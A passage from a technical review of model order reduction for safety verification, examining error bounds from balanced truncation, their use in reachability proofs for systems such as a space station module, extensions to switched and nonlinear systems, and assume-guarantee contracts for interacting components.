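The reduced model inherits the property, because $A_r + A_r^{\mathsf T}$ is a corner block of the same matrix. Now stack the two states into one vector $\bar x = (\tilde x, x_r)$, whose length cannot grow either. The initial-state error of output $i$ is $\bar C_i\bar x(t)$, where the row $\bar C_i$ consists of the $i$-th row of $\tilde C$ followed by minus the $i$-th row of $C_r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

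$$|e_{1,i}(t)| \;\le\; \|\bar C_i\| \cdot \sup_{x_0}\|\bar x_0\| \;=\; \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\bar C_i^{\mathsf T}\bar C_i)}\cdot\sup_{x_0}\|\bar x_0\|.$$

The first theorem of Tran and colleagues omits the square root, although their proof bounds the squared error and therefore yields it. The omission only makes the printed bound too large when the row is longer than 1, but it can make the bound false when the row is shorter. For example, dividing $A$ by 100 and $B$ and $C$ by 10 slows the two-state example down by a factor of 100 and leaves the singular values unchanged. Starting again from $(0, 1)$, the system has an error of 0.0447 at time zero, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.042 but not the correct bound of 0.205. The paper attributes its tabulated values to this theorem and does not make clear whether the software took the root.

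Even the correct bound is loose because it adds the magnitudes of the two models' outputs, which mostly cancel in the error. If we keep every variable, the two models are the same and the error is zero, yet the bound is $2\|\tilde C_i\|\sup\|\tilde x_0\|$. A larger reduced model therefore does not tighten the bound. For the 48-variable building model, the tabulated bound rises from 0.073 with 6 variables to 0.083 with 25.

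### Three ways to compute the error

Han and Krogh bound the error by simulation. At any time, the initial-state error depends linearly on the initial state, so over a polytope of initial states it is largest at a corner. They simulate both models from every corner and take the largest difference. For the input error, they integrate the size of the difference between the impulse responses, which takes one simulation per input. The results are tight, but a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners. The building has 11 uncertain initial values, which gives 2,048 corners, and the space station has $2^{270}$ corners.

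A second method uses matrix inequalities. Let $\bar A$ be the matrix that moves the stacked state $\bar x$, and search for a matrix $P$ with

$$\bar A^{\mathsf T}P + P\bar A < 0, \qquad \bar C_i^{\mathsf T}\bar C_i \le P.$$

The first condition means that $\bar x^{\mathsf T}P\bar x$ always shrinks, and the second that it is at least the squared error. The initial-state error is therefore at most the largest value of $\sqrt{\bar x_0^{\mathsf T}P\bar x_0}$. Tran and colleagues look for the $P$ with the smallest trace. The closed formula of the previous section takes $P$ to be a multiple of the identity (with $\le$ in place of $<$), so if the solver finds the true optimum, the search can only improve on that formula. The drawback is the size of $P$, which has about 39,000 independent entries for the space station with a 10-variable reduced model.

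The third method uses only two closed formulas, the initial-state bound above and the peak bound for the input. The table lists the errors that Tran and colleagues obtained on a personal computer with a limit of two hours per computation. The helicopter entries are for the first of its two outputs, except MATISSE's, which covers both together. The last column uses the peak bound's constant of 2 as printed.

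| Model (variables) | Kept | Simulation from corners | MATISSE | Matrix inequality, simulated input error | Closed formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter (28) | 10 | 0.024 | 160 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| Building (48) | 6 | 0.0058 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.28 |
| Partial differential equation (84) | 10 | out of time | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.92 |
| Space station (270) | 10 | out of time | out of time | out of time | 1.7 |
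| Large test model (1,006) | 20 | out of time | out of time | out of time | 1.3 |

Tran and colleagues attribute MATISSE's error of 160 for the helicopter to badly conditioned matrices. MATISSE also gave a larger error for the partial differential equation with 30 variables (0.75) than with 6 (0.1). Above a hundred variables, only the closed formulas finished, taking 12 seconds for the space station and 48 seconds for the largest model.

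The explosion of corners was avoidable, however. Every initial set in these benchmarks is a box, and at each time the error is a weighted sum $\sum_j c_j(t)\,x_{0,j}$ of the initial values. If value $j$ lies within $r_j$ of a midpoint $m_j$, the worst case is exactly

$$\Big|\sum_j c_jm_j\Big| + \sum_j |c_j|\,r_j.$$

One simulation of the transposed equations per output gives all the weights. For the space station, three simulations would therefore have replaced the $2^{270}$, with the numerical error that any simulation has.

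### What the 2016 experiments proved

Tran and colleagues ran SpaceEx, a reachability tool, on the full models and their abstractions to compute the reachable sets over 20 seconds. The times for the abstractions include the time to build them.

| Model | Variables | Time in full | Variables kept | Time with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 28 | 287 s | 10 | 81 s |
| Building | 48 | 893 s | 6 | 43.5 s |
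| Space station | 270 | over 2 hours | 10 | 84.8 s |
| Large test model | 1,006 | over 2 hours | 10 | 82.8 s |

The building is unsafe if its output reaches 0.008. The 43.5-second run used the matrix-inequality bound, which gives an error of 0.012, so the unsafe region for the reduced model begins at −0.004. An output of zero therefore already counts as possibly unsafe, and the building starts almost at rest. The 20-fold time saving is for computing a reachable set, which in this case does not prove the building safe. Of the four methods, only simulation from the corners gave an error below 0.008. That error was 0.0058, so the reduced model's output would have to stay below 0.0022.

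They did claim a proof for the space station. JuliaReach's *International Space Station* describes the model as the station's Russian service module, with three inputs and three outputs.

The proved bound on the 10-variable abstraction's input error is 1.7 for every output, which is 3,400 times the third output's limit of 0.0005. Han and Krogh cite the same book for the peak bound but give its constant as 4, which agrees with the correction in the previous section and raises the bound to 3.4. Keeping 25 variables lowers the printed bound only to 0.47. With any of these bounds, the tightened safe set is empty, so no proof is possible however well the reduced model behaves.

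The proof succeeded because Tran and colleagues replaced the proved bound on the input error with a simulated one. For the third output, the simulated value was 0.00009, and the closed formula for the initial state added 0.00021. The total of 0.0003 leaves ±0.0002 for the reduced model, and its computed reachable set fits within that range. With the abstraction, verification took 85 seconds, whereas without it there was no answer after two hours, but the result depends on a simulated bound that nobody proved.

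The result is not certified in the sense that a verifier would require. Tran and colleagues note that a simulated bound can fall below the true one, and propose inflating it by a factor $1 + \gamma$, assuming that the simulation's relative error is less than $\gamma$. The guarantee would then depend on that assumption, and they did not inflate the errors they used for the space station, which are plain sums. The doubt about the missing square root also applies to the 0.00021. Still, the simulated input error would have to be too small by a factor of about 3 before the third output's range closed completely, and a careful simulation of a linear system is rarely that wrong. The result is therefore good evidence, but not a proof, that the station's component is safe.

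Turning the simulated figure into a proved one looks feasible. Let $h(t) = \bar C_ie^{\bar At}\bar B$ be the impulse response of the error, where $\bar B$ stacks $\tilde B$ on $B_r$. The length of the stacked state cannot grow, so $h$ cannot change faster than $L = \|\bar C_i\bar A\|\,\|\bar B\|$. If we sample $|h|$ every $s$ seconds over a period $T$, the Riemann sum differs from the true integral by at most $LTs/2$. Adding that amount and a bound on rounding errors to the simulated figure would be enough. The closed formulas and the matrix inequalities also need a rounding check, because software computes the balanced matrices and the matrix $P$ in floating-point arithmetic.

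The closed formulas work best on the 1,006-variable model, whose output must stay below 45. With 20 variables kept, the proved bound is about 1.3, nearly all of it from the initial state, so the reduced model's output must stay below 43.7. Even with 10 variables and the corrected constant, the error is about 5.7. Tran and colleagues do not report a verdict for this model, but the method gives a usable bound without any simulation. It does better here than on the space station largely because the specification is looser. A bound of 1.3 is small compared with 45, but even a bound a thousand times smaller would be too large for the space station's limit of ±0.0005.

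### Verifying the full model directly

The comparison with SpaceEx is out of date. The latest competition report for linear systems, by Althoff and colleagues (2026), gives no time for the unreduced space station because the organisers had already dropped it. *ARCH COMP23 Category Report Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* (2023) still lists it as a benchmark "of medium size", and Althoff et al. (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Linear Dynamics*, record its removal. The closest substitute is a clamped beam with very little damping and a load that may vary at any moment. With 200 variables, CORA verified it in 0.40 seconds and JuliaReach in 1.99; with 1,000 variables, they took 5.38 and 70 seconds. The station has 270 variables, which is between these sizes, so today's tools should handle it without reduction. Reduction also has an inherent disadvantage for purely linear systems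 with few outputs, because the transposed simulations that give a tight error bound use the full model and also give the range of its outputs directly. This is another reason reduction matters mainly for systems that also switch.

Han and Krogh's example was an electronic throttle with seven continuous variables and a controller that switches with the sign of an output. The throttle had to settle between 0.95 and 1.05 within 0.2 seconds. When they reduced the model to five variables, the proved bound on the input error was 0.11, wider than that band. They verified the requirement using errors estimated by simulation instead, 0.0032 and 0.0003 for the two outputs. With four variables, the simulated errors grew to 0.048 and 0.0053. Widening the reachable set by these errors made it include both positive and negative values of the output that controls the switching, so the reduced model could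 take a transition that the full model never takes.

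## Do the error bounds survive switching, instability and nonlinearity?

The bounds so far cover a single stable linear system. A hybrid system changes its equations at every switch, and balanced truncation keeps different variables in each mode, so a variable that hardly matters in one mode can matter a great deal in the next. Suppose the building's only thermometer is in the server room, and a perfectly insulated door separates that room from the storeroom. While the door is shut, the storeroom's temperature has no effect on the output, so truncation removes it with zero output error. When the door opens, air from the storeroom reaches the thermometer, but the reduced model has no variable for that air's temperature. A bound on the output error is therefore not enough to extend a proof across a switch, because the next mode starts from the whole state.

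### Widening the guards

The reduced model can also switch at the wrong time or not at all. Suppose the room with the thermostat peaks at 21.1 degrees in the full model and at 20.9 in the reduced one. The heater can turn off only at 21 degrees or above, so the full model can switch and the reduced model cannot. If the full model does switch, the two models follow different equations, and error bounds for a single mode no longer limit the gap between them.

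Tran and colleagues sketch a remedy as future work. They would treat every variable that appears in a guard or an invariant as an output of that mode, so that it has its own error bound, and then widen the guards and invariants by that bound. The safe set, by contrast, shrinks by the error. With a bound of 0.3 degrees, the reduced model's heater may turn off from 20.7 degrees upwards and may stay on up to 22.3. Whenever the full model can switch, the reduced model can switch at the same moment, so every history of the full model has a counterpart with the same switching times.

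The drawback is that the range in which the heater may turn off grows from 1 degree to 1.6, and the reduced model gains spurious transitions, like the four-variable throttle of Han and Krogh. If the error bound reaches 1 degree, the reduced heater may turn off and on again at 20 degrees. It can then switch back and forth without any time passing, so a reachability computation may never finish.

### How the error accumulates

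The error at a switch becomes an initial-state error in the next mode. To follow it, write the full state in the balanced coordinates of the current mode, fill up the reduced state with zeros for the variables it lacks, and let $d$ be the difference between the two vectors. In the notation of the balanced matrices,

$$d' = \tilde A d + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ A_{21}x_r + B_2u \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term cannot make $d$ longer, because in balanced coordinates the length of a state never grows without input. The second term adds new mismatch through the discarded variables. At a switch from mode $p$ to mode $q$, the vector passes through the change of coordinates $T_qT_p^{-1}$, which can stretch it, and the new mode discards variables of its own, which adds more. If $e_k$ is the length of $d$ just after the $k$-th switch, then

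$$e_{k+1} \le \rho\, e_k + \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ covers the new mismatch, and $\rho$ is the shrinkage during one stay in a mode times the stretching at the switch. If the two models start without any mismatch, repeating the step gives

$$e_k \le \delta\,\frac{1-\rho^k}{1-\rho} \qquad (\rho \ne 1).$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the error stays below 0.2 however often the system switches. With $\rho = 1.2$, the bound is about 18.7 after 20 switches. Keeping more variables lowers $\delta$, but the $\delta$ needed shrinks quickly as switches accumulate. Holding the bound at 0.2 with $\rho = 1.2$ requires a $\delta$ of about 0.001 for 20 switches and about 0.00003 for 40. The guards must widen with $e_k$, so a growing error also creates more spurious switches.

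How long the system stays in each mode often decides which case applies. Suppose the mismatch halves every hour and each switch can double it. If every stay lasts at least two hours, $\rho$ is at most 0.5. If a stay can be as short as 44 minutes, $\rho$ can reach 1.2. A certificate for a switching system may therefore need a proved minimum time between switches, which the single-mode theory does not require.

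### The periodically switched motors

The one switching example that Tran and colleagues verify avoids all of this. Two motors repeatedly turn clockwise for 0.1 seconds and anticlockwise for 0.15 seconds, and a controller keeps their positions close together. The full model has 8 variables and the reduced model has 5. In the two modes, the error bounds for the first motor's position are 0.0234 and 0.0228, and those for the distance between the motors are 0.0189 and 0.0177. These bounds come partly from matrix inequalities and partly from simulation. The unsafe regions are ellipses, and accounting for the error bounds enlarges their radii by 57%. The reduced model's reachable set over 20 seconds stays outside the enlarged ellipses, so Tran and colleagues conclude that the motors are safe.

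A clock determines the switching times, so the reduced model cannot miss a switch. At every switch the model also resets the state to a known small box, so no error passes from one mode to the next and, in effect, $\rho = 0$. Tran and colleagues justify the resets by citing impulsive controllers that return a state to its starting region. The switches also involve no change of coordinates, because the two modes have the same $A$ and $C$ and their $B$ matrices differ only in sign, which gives them the same Gramians. Without the resets, the motors would be one linear system whose input changes sign, and the ordinary error bounds would apply. The example shows that the software handles a switched model, but it does not test whether error bounds still hold under switching.

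### One pair of Gramians for all modes

If all modes shared one set of balancing coordinates, nothing would stretch at a switch. Petreczky, Wisniewski and Leth (2013), in *Balanced truncation for linear switched systems*, analyse a method that works this way. It looks for two positive definite matrices $P$ and $Q$ that satisfy, for every mode $q$,

$$A_qP + PA_q^{\mathsf T} + B_qB_q^{\mathsf T} \le 0, \qquad A_q^{\mathsf T}Q + QA_q + C_q^{\mathsf T}C_q \le 0.$$

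These are the Lyapunov equations with "equals zero" relaxed to "at most zero", because one matrix cannot usually solve the equations of several modes exactly. The method then balances $P$ and $Q$ and keeps the same first $k$ variables in every mode. Petreczky and colleagues prove that the classical energy bound, twice the sum of the discarded $\sigma_j$ times the size of the input, then holds for every switching signal and does not grow with the number of switches. The $\sigma_j$ are now the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$.

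The initial-state bound of the previous section holds here too. Adding the two balanced inequalities and repeating the eigenvector argument shows that $\tilde A_q + \tilde A_q^{\mathsf T}$ is negative semidefinite in every mode. Without input, the state vector therefore never gets longer, however the system switches, and $\rho$ is at most 1.

The method needs the matrices $P$ and $Q$ to exist, which is a demanding condition. With strict inequalities, Petreczky and colleagues show that they exist exactly when the system is quadratically stable, meaning that one positive definite matrix $M$ satisfies $A_q^{\mathsf T}M + MA_q < 0$ for all modes at once. Stability of each mode is not enough. Consider

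$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -10 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 10 \\ -1 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In either mode alone, the state spirals in to zero. Suppose instead that the state starts at $(1, 0)$ in mode 1, and the system switches to mode 2 when the first variable reaches zero and back to mode 1 when the second one does. After about one time unit the state is near $(-9, 0)$, and the next round makes it about 9 times larger again, so no common matrix can exist for this pair.

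The bound can also be loose, because many pairs $P$ and $Q$ satisfy the inequalities and some are poor choices. Petreczky and colleagues give a three-variable example with a single mode and the values 2, 1 and 0.5. Removing the last variable leaves a two-variable model in which the input never affects the second variable, so one variable would have been enough. The bound on the error's worst-case gain is 1, while the true gain is 1/3. They take the unneeded variable as a sign that the method may be too conservative.

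The theorem leaves two gaps for hybrid verification. First, it assumes that both models receive the same external switching signal, whereas in a hybrid system the state determines when a switch can happen. Widening the guards closes this gap, since the reduced model can then switch when the full model does. Second, widening a guard requires a bound on the error at each moment, and the theorem bounds only the error's energy.

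In *Balanced truncation for linear switched systems*, Gosea, Petreczky and colleagues (2017) solve coupled Lyapunov equations to get a separate pair of Gramians for each mode. Each Gramian measures the energy over all switching sequences that start or end in its mode. They report that the reduced models stay stable and that error bounds are possible, but the coordinates again change from mode to mode.

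A system with a fixed switching schedule can also count as a time-varying system. *Balanced Truncation Model Reduction of Nonstationary Systems Interconnected over Arbitrary Graphs* (2017) proves the "twice the sum" bound for such systems in discrete time. Each time step adds its own discarded values to the sum, which may be infinite if the system runs forever.

Another option is to construct the switching rule instead of verifying a given one. Le Coënt, de Vuyst and colleagues do this by combining reduced models with set-based methods, so that the system has the required properties by design.

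### Unstable modes

An unstable system lacks the Gramians that truncation needs. The usual remedy is to change coordinates so that the system splits into a stable part and an unstable part that do not influence each other and whose outputs add up to the system's output. We keep the unstable part whole and truncate only the stable part, so all the error comes from the stable part and the earlier bounds apply. This works well if a thousand-variable model has two or three unstable variables, but if half are unstable, the reduced model still has at least five hundred variables.

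The initial-state bound of Tran and colleagues needs a stable system, but they note that the method of Girard and Pappas, which uses matrix inequalities, also handles unstable ones. It can do so because an approximate bisimulation limits only the difference between two systems. If both models contain the same unstable variables and start with the same values for them, those values stay equal as they grow, and only the difference in the other variables has to shrink.

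Both remedies require exact agreement in the unstable variables, which a switch usually destroys. A mismatch in a variable with growth rate $\lambda$ grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda\tau}$ during a stay of length $\tau$. With $\lambda\tau = 0.18$ and no other effects, $\rho$ is already 1.2. A hybrid system with an unstable mode therefore needs to spend enough time in stable modes between visits to the unstable one to undo the growth.

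One can also truncate the unstable variables themselves over a limited period by choosing $\alpha$ large enough that $A - \alpha I$ is stable, reducing that system, and adding $\alpha I$ back to the reduced state matrix. The energy bound then holds up to time $T$ with an extra factor $e^{\alpha T}$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $T = 20$, the factor is about 22,000.

### Why nonlinear systems have no general bound

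The proofs for linear systems split the error into an initial-state part and an input part, and they rely on the output doubling when the input doubles. Neither the split nor the scaling holds for nonlinear systems. For example, the state of $x' = x - x^3$ settles at 1 if it starts at 0.001 and at $-1$ if it starts at $-0.001$. A reduction that shifts the starting state by 0.002 can therefore change the final output by 2, so a bound proportional to the shift would need a constant of at least 1,000.

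Some classes of nonlinear equations do have error bounds. The equations of a bilinear system contain products of a state variable and an input but no products of two state variables. *Type II balanced truncation for deterministic bilinear control systems* (2017) proves an error bound like the one for linear systems, using one choice of Gramians, and notes that nobody had yet proved it for the older choice. Error bounds are harder to obtain when the equations also contain products of two state variables. *Tree-based solution representations for quadratic bilinear systems and their consequences* (2026) states that no error bound existed for the reduction of such systems and derives one from Gramians. It is still an open question whether discarding small singular values makes that bound small, so users cannot yet tell from the singular values how many variables to keep.

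Carleman linearisation avoids the nonlinearity by adding variables. For $x' = -x + x^2$, let $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = x^2$. Then $z_1' = -z_1 + z_2$ and $z_2' = -2z_2 + 2z_3$, where $z_3 = x^3$, and so on without end. Cutting the chain at some degree leaves a finite linear system. *New convergence results for Carleman linearization* (2026) gives explicit bounds on the truncation error, and these shrink exponentially with the degree over a certified period of time. The linear system is much larger than the original (10 variables become 11,110 at degree 4), but linear tools handle such sizes far better than nonlinear tools do. Forets and Schilling had already used the approach for reachability analysis of weakly nonlinear systems that dissipate energy.

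### Incremental balancing

Another approach limits how far two runs of the same system can drift apart. A system has incremental gain $\gamma$ if, for every pair of inputs, the outputs differ by at most $\gamma$ times the difference between the inputs, measured by energy. In *Model reduction of nonlinear systems with bounded incremental L2 gain*, Besselink, van de Wouw and Nijmeijer study systems with a large linear part and a small nonlinear part. They reduce only the linear part, with standard methods, and prove an error bound assuming the nonlinear part has a finite incremental gain.

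A short argument shows what that assumption does. Let the nonlinear part have incremental gain $\gamma$, let the linear part amplify signals by at most $g$ on their way back to it, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error that reducing the linear part adds directly to the signal entering the nonlinear part. The total error $e$ in that signal then satisfies $e \le \varepsilon + g\gamma e$, so

$$e \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - g\gamma} \quad \text{if } g\gamma < 1.$$

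The feedback doubles the error if $g\gamma = 0.5$ and multiplies it by 20 if $g\gamma = 0.95$.

*Generalized incremental balanced truncation for nonlinear systems* applies balancing directly to the nonlinear equations. It replaces the two Gramians with two energy functions that compare pairs of trajectories. The reduced model is provably stable, with or without input, and its error has a computable bound. These guarantees require the part of the equations that does not involve the input to be anti-symmetric, $f(-x) = -f(x)$, which rules out every quadratic term.

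*Controller Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Generalized Differential Balancing* (2021) applies a related method to a chain of 100 variables in which each variable decays towards zero and the sine of its difference from each neighbour pulls on it. Five variables are enough to approximate the chain accurately, and the error bounds suggest that fewer than five could give a very large error. A proof would also have to show that the chain never comes near states where all neighbours differ by $\pi$. The linearised equations are unstable at those states, so no single pair of constant Gramians works for the whole state space.

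### Bounds computed after the reduction

Many engineers reduce nonlinear models by projection, without any balancing. They simulate the full model, find a few directions that capture most of the recorded states, collect them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and approximate the full state $x$ by $Vx_r$. An a posteriori bound, which one computes after running the reduced model, does not need to know how $V$ came about. Insert the reduced solution into the full equations $x' = f(x, u)$ and record what is left over, the residual $r = f(Vx_r, u) - Vx_r'$. Let $\mu$ be a number such that $(f(a,u) - f(b,u))\cdot(a - b) \le \mu\|a-b\|^2$ for all states $a$ and $b$ in the region of interest. The error $e = x - Vx_r$ then satisfies

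$$\|e(t)\| \le e^{\mu t}\|e(0)\| + \int_0^t e^{\mu(t-s)}\,\|r(s)\|\,ds.$$

Whether the bound is useful depends on the sign of $\mu$. If the initial error is zero and the residual never exceeds 0.001, the error stays below 0.001 forever when $\mu = -1$, but the bound reaches 22 after ten time units when $\mu = 1$. Safety verification also needs a limit on the residual over the reduced model's whole reachable set, because a single run gives a limit only along that run.

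*Certified Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Reaction–Diffusion Systems* (Ouchdiri, Maghenem and colleagues, 2026) uses projection in a reachability proof. The systems model a substance that spreads along a line while it reacts, with constant parameters known only to lie within given ranges. The method discretises the line into 100 points, reduces the resulting 100 equations by projection, computes the reachable set of the reduced model with CORA, and widens that set by the discretisation and projection errors. Both examples cover a period of one time unit.

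| Equation | Variables kept | Discretisation error | Reduction error | CORA's over-approximation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | 2 | 0.00017 | 0.00073 | 0.00031 | 186 s |
| Logistic growth | 6 | 0.00028 | 0.0029 | 0.0049 | 700 s |

These examples are small compared with the 1,006-variable linear model in the previous section, and they have no switches or time-varying inputs. Like the bounds for unstable systems, the error bound behind them loosens quickly as the time horizon $T$ grows. For a fixed parameter value, the reduction error is at most $\sqrt{C_0}$ times a measure of how much of the full solution the chosen directions miss, where $C_0 = 2 + 2e^{(2\mu+1)T}(1 + L^2T)$ and $L$ limits the slope of the reaction term. For the Allen–Cahn example, $\mu \approx 0.26$ and $L = 0.7$, so $\sqrt{C_0}$ is about 4 for $T = 1$ and about 7,000 for $T = 10$.

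The table also lists a reduction error of 0.00073, which the theorem does not support. To cover all parameter values and not just the simulated ones, Ouchdiri and colleagues add a term proportional to the largest distance between an allowed parameter value and the nearest simulated one, which is about 0.029 for Allen–Cahn. Inserting the example's values into their formulas gives a reduction error of at least 10, although the solution always lies between 0 and 1. The 0.00073 must therefore come from a tighter estimate, and the paper does not give one that holds for all parameter values. All 200 test trajectories stay inside the computed set, which is good evidence that the reduced model is accurate, but the set is not yet certified. More simulations would not close the gap, because the formula would need parameter samples about a ten-billionth apart to reach 0.00073, but a sharper estimate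 of how the error varies between samples might close it.

Certificates based on measurements do not yet cover nonlinear systems either. *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (2025) constructs reduced models of systems whose equations are unknown, but leaves nonlinear systems to future work. For one example, it proves an output error bound of 0.8609, and all the plotted errors stay below that value.

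## What is an assume-guarantee contract, and when may components rely on each other?

Model order reduction of a hybrid system requires tracking the approximation error through every change of mode. Assume-guarantee reasoning instead keeps the original equations and proves a contract for each component, consisting of an assumption and a guarantee. The contracts must then together imply that the whole system is safe, which is easy to show if influence between components runs in only one direction. If components influence each other, the system can be unsafe even when every contract is true.

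### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour is a record of all the signals in a system over time. For a boiler that feeds a radiator in a room, a behaviour records the mains voltage, the water temperature and the room temperature at every moment. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of sets of behaviours, where $A$ is the assumption and $G$ is the guarantee. For the boiler, $A_1$ contains the behaviours in which the voltage always stays between 220 and 240 volts, and $G_1$ those in which the water always stays between 50 and 60 degrees. For the radiator, $A_2$ contains the behaviours in which the water always stays between 45 and 65 degrees, and $G_2$ those in which the room always stays between 18 and 22 degrees.

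A component is also a set of behaviours, namely the set $M$ that its equations allow. It satisfies the contract if

$$M \cap A \subseteq G.$$

A boiler that delivers lukewarm water when the voltage drops to 180 V still satisfies its contract, because that behaviour lies outside the assumption $A_1$. A model with no behaviours satisfies every contract, so a component's model must accept any input its neighbours could send.

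Saturating a contract means adding to $G$ every behaviour outside $A$. The same components satisfy the contract as before, but the test becomes $M \subseteq G$. Saturated contracts are also easy to compare, because one refines another if its assumption set is at least as large and its guarantee set is no larger. For example, a boiler contract that covers voltages from 200 to 250 and guarantees water between 52 and 58 degrees refines the contract above. Any boiler that satisfies the new contract can replace the old one without a new proof for the radiator.

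Two saturated contracts combine into a contract for the pair:

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{G_1 \cap G_2},$$

where the bar means "all behaviours outside". The standard reference for this algebra is the monograph *Contracts for System Design* by Benveniste and colleagues (2018), and Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, give the same formula for any number of components. The guarantee is easy to understand, since both components keep to their contracts. The formula for $A$ gives the largest set of behaviours for which each component's guarantee, together with $A$, implies the other component's assumption. It includes the behaviours that break one of the contracts because they never occur, so including them costs nothing.

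For the heating system, the combined assumption $A$ contains every behaviour with a voltage between 220 and 240. Each such behaviour either breaks one of the contracts, which puts it in $A$ by definition, or has water between 50 and 60 degrees, within the radiator's range. The pair therefore refines the contract the owner wants, which assumes only a normal voltage and guarantees a room between 18 and 22 degrees.

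If the boiler guaranteed only 40 to 60 degrees, a behaviour with 230 volts and water at 42 degrees would satisfy both saturated contracts but lie outside the combined assumption. The pair would depend on warm enough water, which nothing outside the pair can provide, so the refinement would fail.

*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) had already defined satisfaction, refinement (under the name "dominance") and composition in a form that covers continuous time. In *Pacti*, Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2024) present a tool that computes the algebra's operations.

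### Where the idea came from

The idea began with concurrent programs. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), studied processes that exchange messages. In their specifications, if the assumption holds for all messages up to some point, the guarantee holds through the next message. Cliff Jones (1983) did something similar for programs that share memory, with a "rely" condition that limits what other programs may change and a "guarantee" condition that limits what the program itself may change.

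*Composing Specifications* (1993), by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, examines when circular proofs are sound. In a circular proof, each component's guarantee depends on the guarantees of the others. The paper's conditions centre on safety properties, which can only fail at a definite moment. The same restriction appears in the continuous theory.

### Chains and loops

The boiler and the radiator form a chain. The boiler's contract depends only on the mains, so its guarantee holds when the voltage is normal, and that guarantee establishes the radiator's assumption. The same argument works for any network without loops. The guarantees of components that depend only on the outside world hold first, and every other component's guarantee then follows from those of the components that feed it.

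In a loop, the tracing never ends. Consider two components that both start at zero:

$$x_1' = \sqrt{|x_2|}, \qquad x_2' = \sqrt{|x_1|}.$$

The contract for each component assumes that the other stays at zero and guarantees that its own variable stays at zero. Both contracts are true, because a variable whose rate of change is zero does not move. Together they do not imply that both variables stay at zero forever, because $x_1 = x_2 = t^2/4$ is also a solution: its rate of change, $t/2$, is the square root of $t^2/4$. The variables can also stay at zero until any time $c$ and then follow $(t-c)^2/4$.

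The problem shows up in the composition formula. The combined guarantee contains the behaviours in which both variables are always zero, but also those in which neither is always zero, because then both assumptions fail and both saturated contracts hold. The combined assumption excludes these last behaviours. The pair is therefore safe only if its environment prevents the two variables from both leaving zero, and here the pair has no environment.

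Kanno and colleagues prove that this happens with every loop when only the components' contracts are known. A set of contracts is then sufficient for the whole system if and only if each component's guarantee satisfies what its neighbours assume about it and the graph of assumptions has no loop. The graph has an edge from one component to another only if the first could violate what the second assumes. Weakening one assumption until it covers everything the neighbour could do therefore breaks the loop, but the component that relies on that assumption may then be impossible to prove safe.

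### Guarantees that outlast their assumptions

When components rely on each other in a loop, sound reasoning has to take time into account. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) distinguishes two ways to satisfy a contract. A component satisfies it weakly if, whenever the assumption has held up to time $t$, the guarantee has held up to time $t$. It satisfies the contract strongly if its output starts within the guarantee and, whenever the assumption has held up to time $t$, the output stays within the guarantee until some later time $t + \delta$.

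Suppose every component satisfies its contract strongly with the same $\delta$, and every guarantee fits the neighbours' assumptions. The proof for the loop is then an induction over time:

1. At time zero, every output lies within its guarantee.
2. If all guarantees have held up to time $t$, then so have all assumptions, because they follow from the guarantees.
3. Strong satisfaction extends every guarantee to time $t + \delta$, and the argument returns to step 2.

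With $\delta = 0.1$, a hundred rounds cover ten time units. The reasoning is no longer circular, because each guarantee depends only on the past of the others. The square-root loop satisfies its contracts weakly but not strongly, because $x_1$ leaves zero at the same moment as $x_2$.

Saoud and colleagues allow $\delta$ to depend on the moment and on the trajectory. This makes the condition easier to meet, but too weak to ensure that a feedback loop stays within its contract. For example, suppose a component copies its input to its output, and its contract keeps both strictly between $-1$ and 1. Because the signals are continuous, an input of 0.9 cannot reach 1 instantly, so some $\delta$ always exists. If we feed the output back into the input, the equation becomes $y = y$, and every continuous signal that starts at zero solves it, including $y = t$, which leaves the range at time 1. For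 that signal, $\delta$ must be less than $1 - t$ at time $t$, so the steps shrink and never get past time 1.

If the guarantee includes the endpoints $-1$ and 1, the copying component no longer satisfies the contract strongly, because a signal at 1 can leave immediately. Saoud and colleagues therefore require that if the guarantee held at all times before a moment, it also holds at that moment. This is true when outputs are continuous and the sets are closed (they include their boundary). For open sets, *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Liu, Saoud and colleagues, 2022) introduced uniform strong satisfaction, in which one fixed $\delta$ works at all times. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas, 2023) extended it to robots with joint tasks. Their results need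 only weak satisfaction in networks without loops, but uniform strong satisfaction in networks with loops.

Saoud and colleagues prove that, when guarantees are closed, only one component in each loop needs to satisfy its contract strongly. That component's guarantee holds for $\delta$ longer than its assumption, so the other components' guarantees follow in order, as in a chain.

### How to obtain strong satisfaction

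A delay is enough to let the components rely on each other. Suppose the first component in the square-root loop reads $x_2$ with a delay of 0.1. If $x_2$ has been zero up to time $t$, then $x_1$ stays at zero until $t + 0.1$, and by induction both variables stay at zero forever. Saoud and colleagues show that sampling the output at discrete times has the same effect, since the component then reacts to a past value.

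The result holds only for the system with the delay, and even there a tiny change in the initial values can break it. Without a delay, two variables that start at $10^{-12}$ instead of zero reach about 1 after two time units, as the solution $t^2/4$ does. A short delay slows this growth very little. An ordinary simulation can hide the problem because each step uses values from the step before, so a simulation that starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

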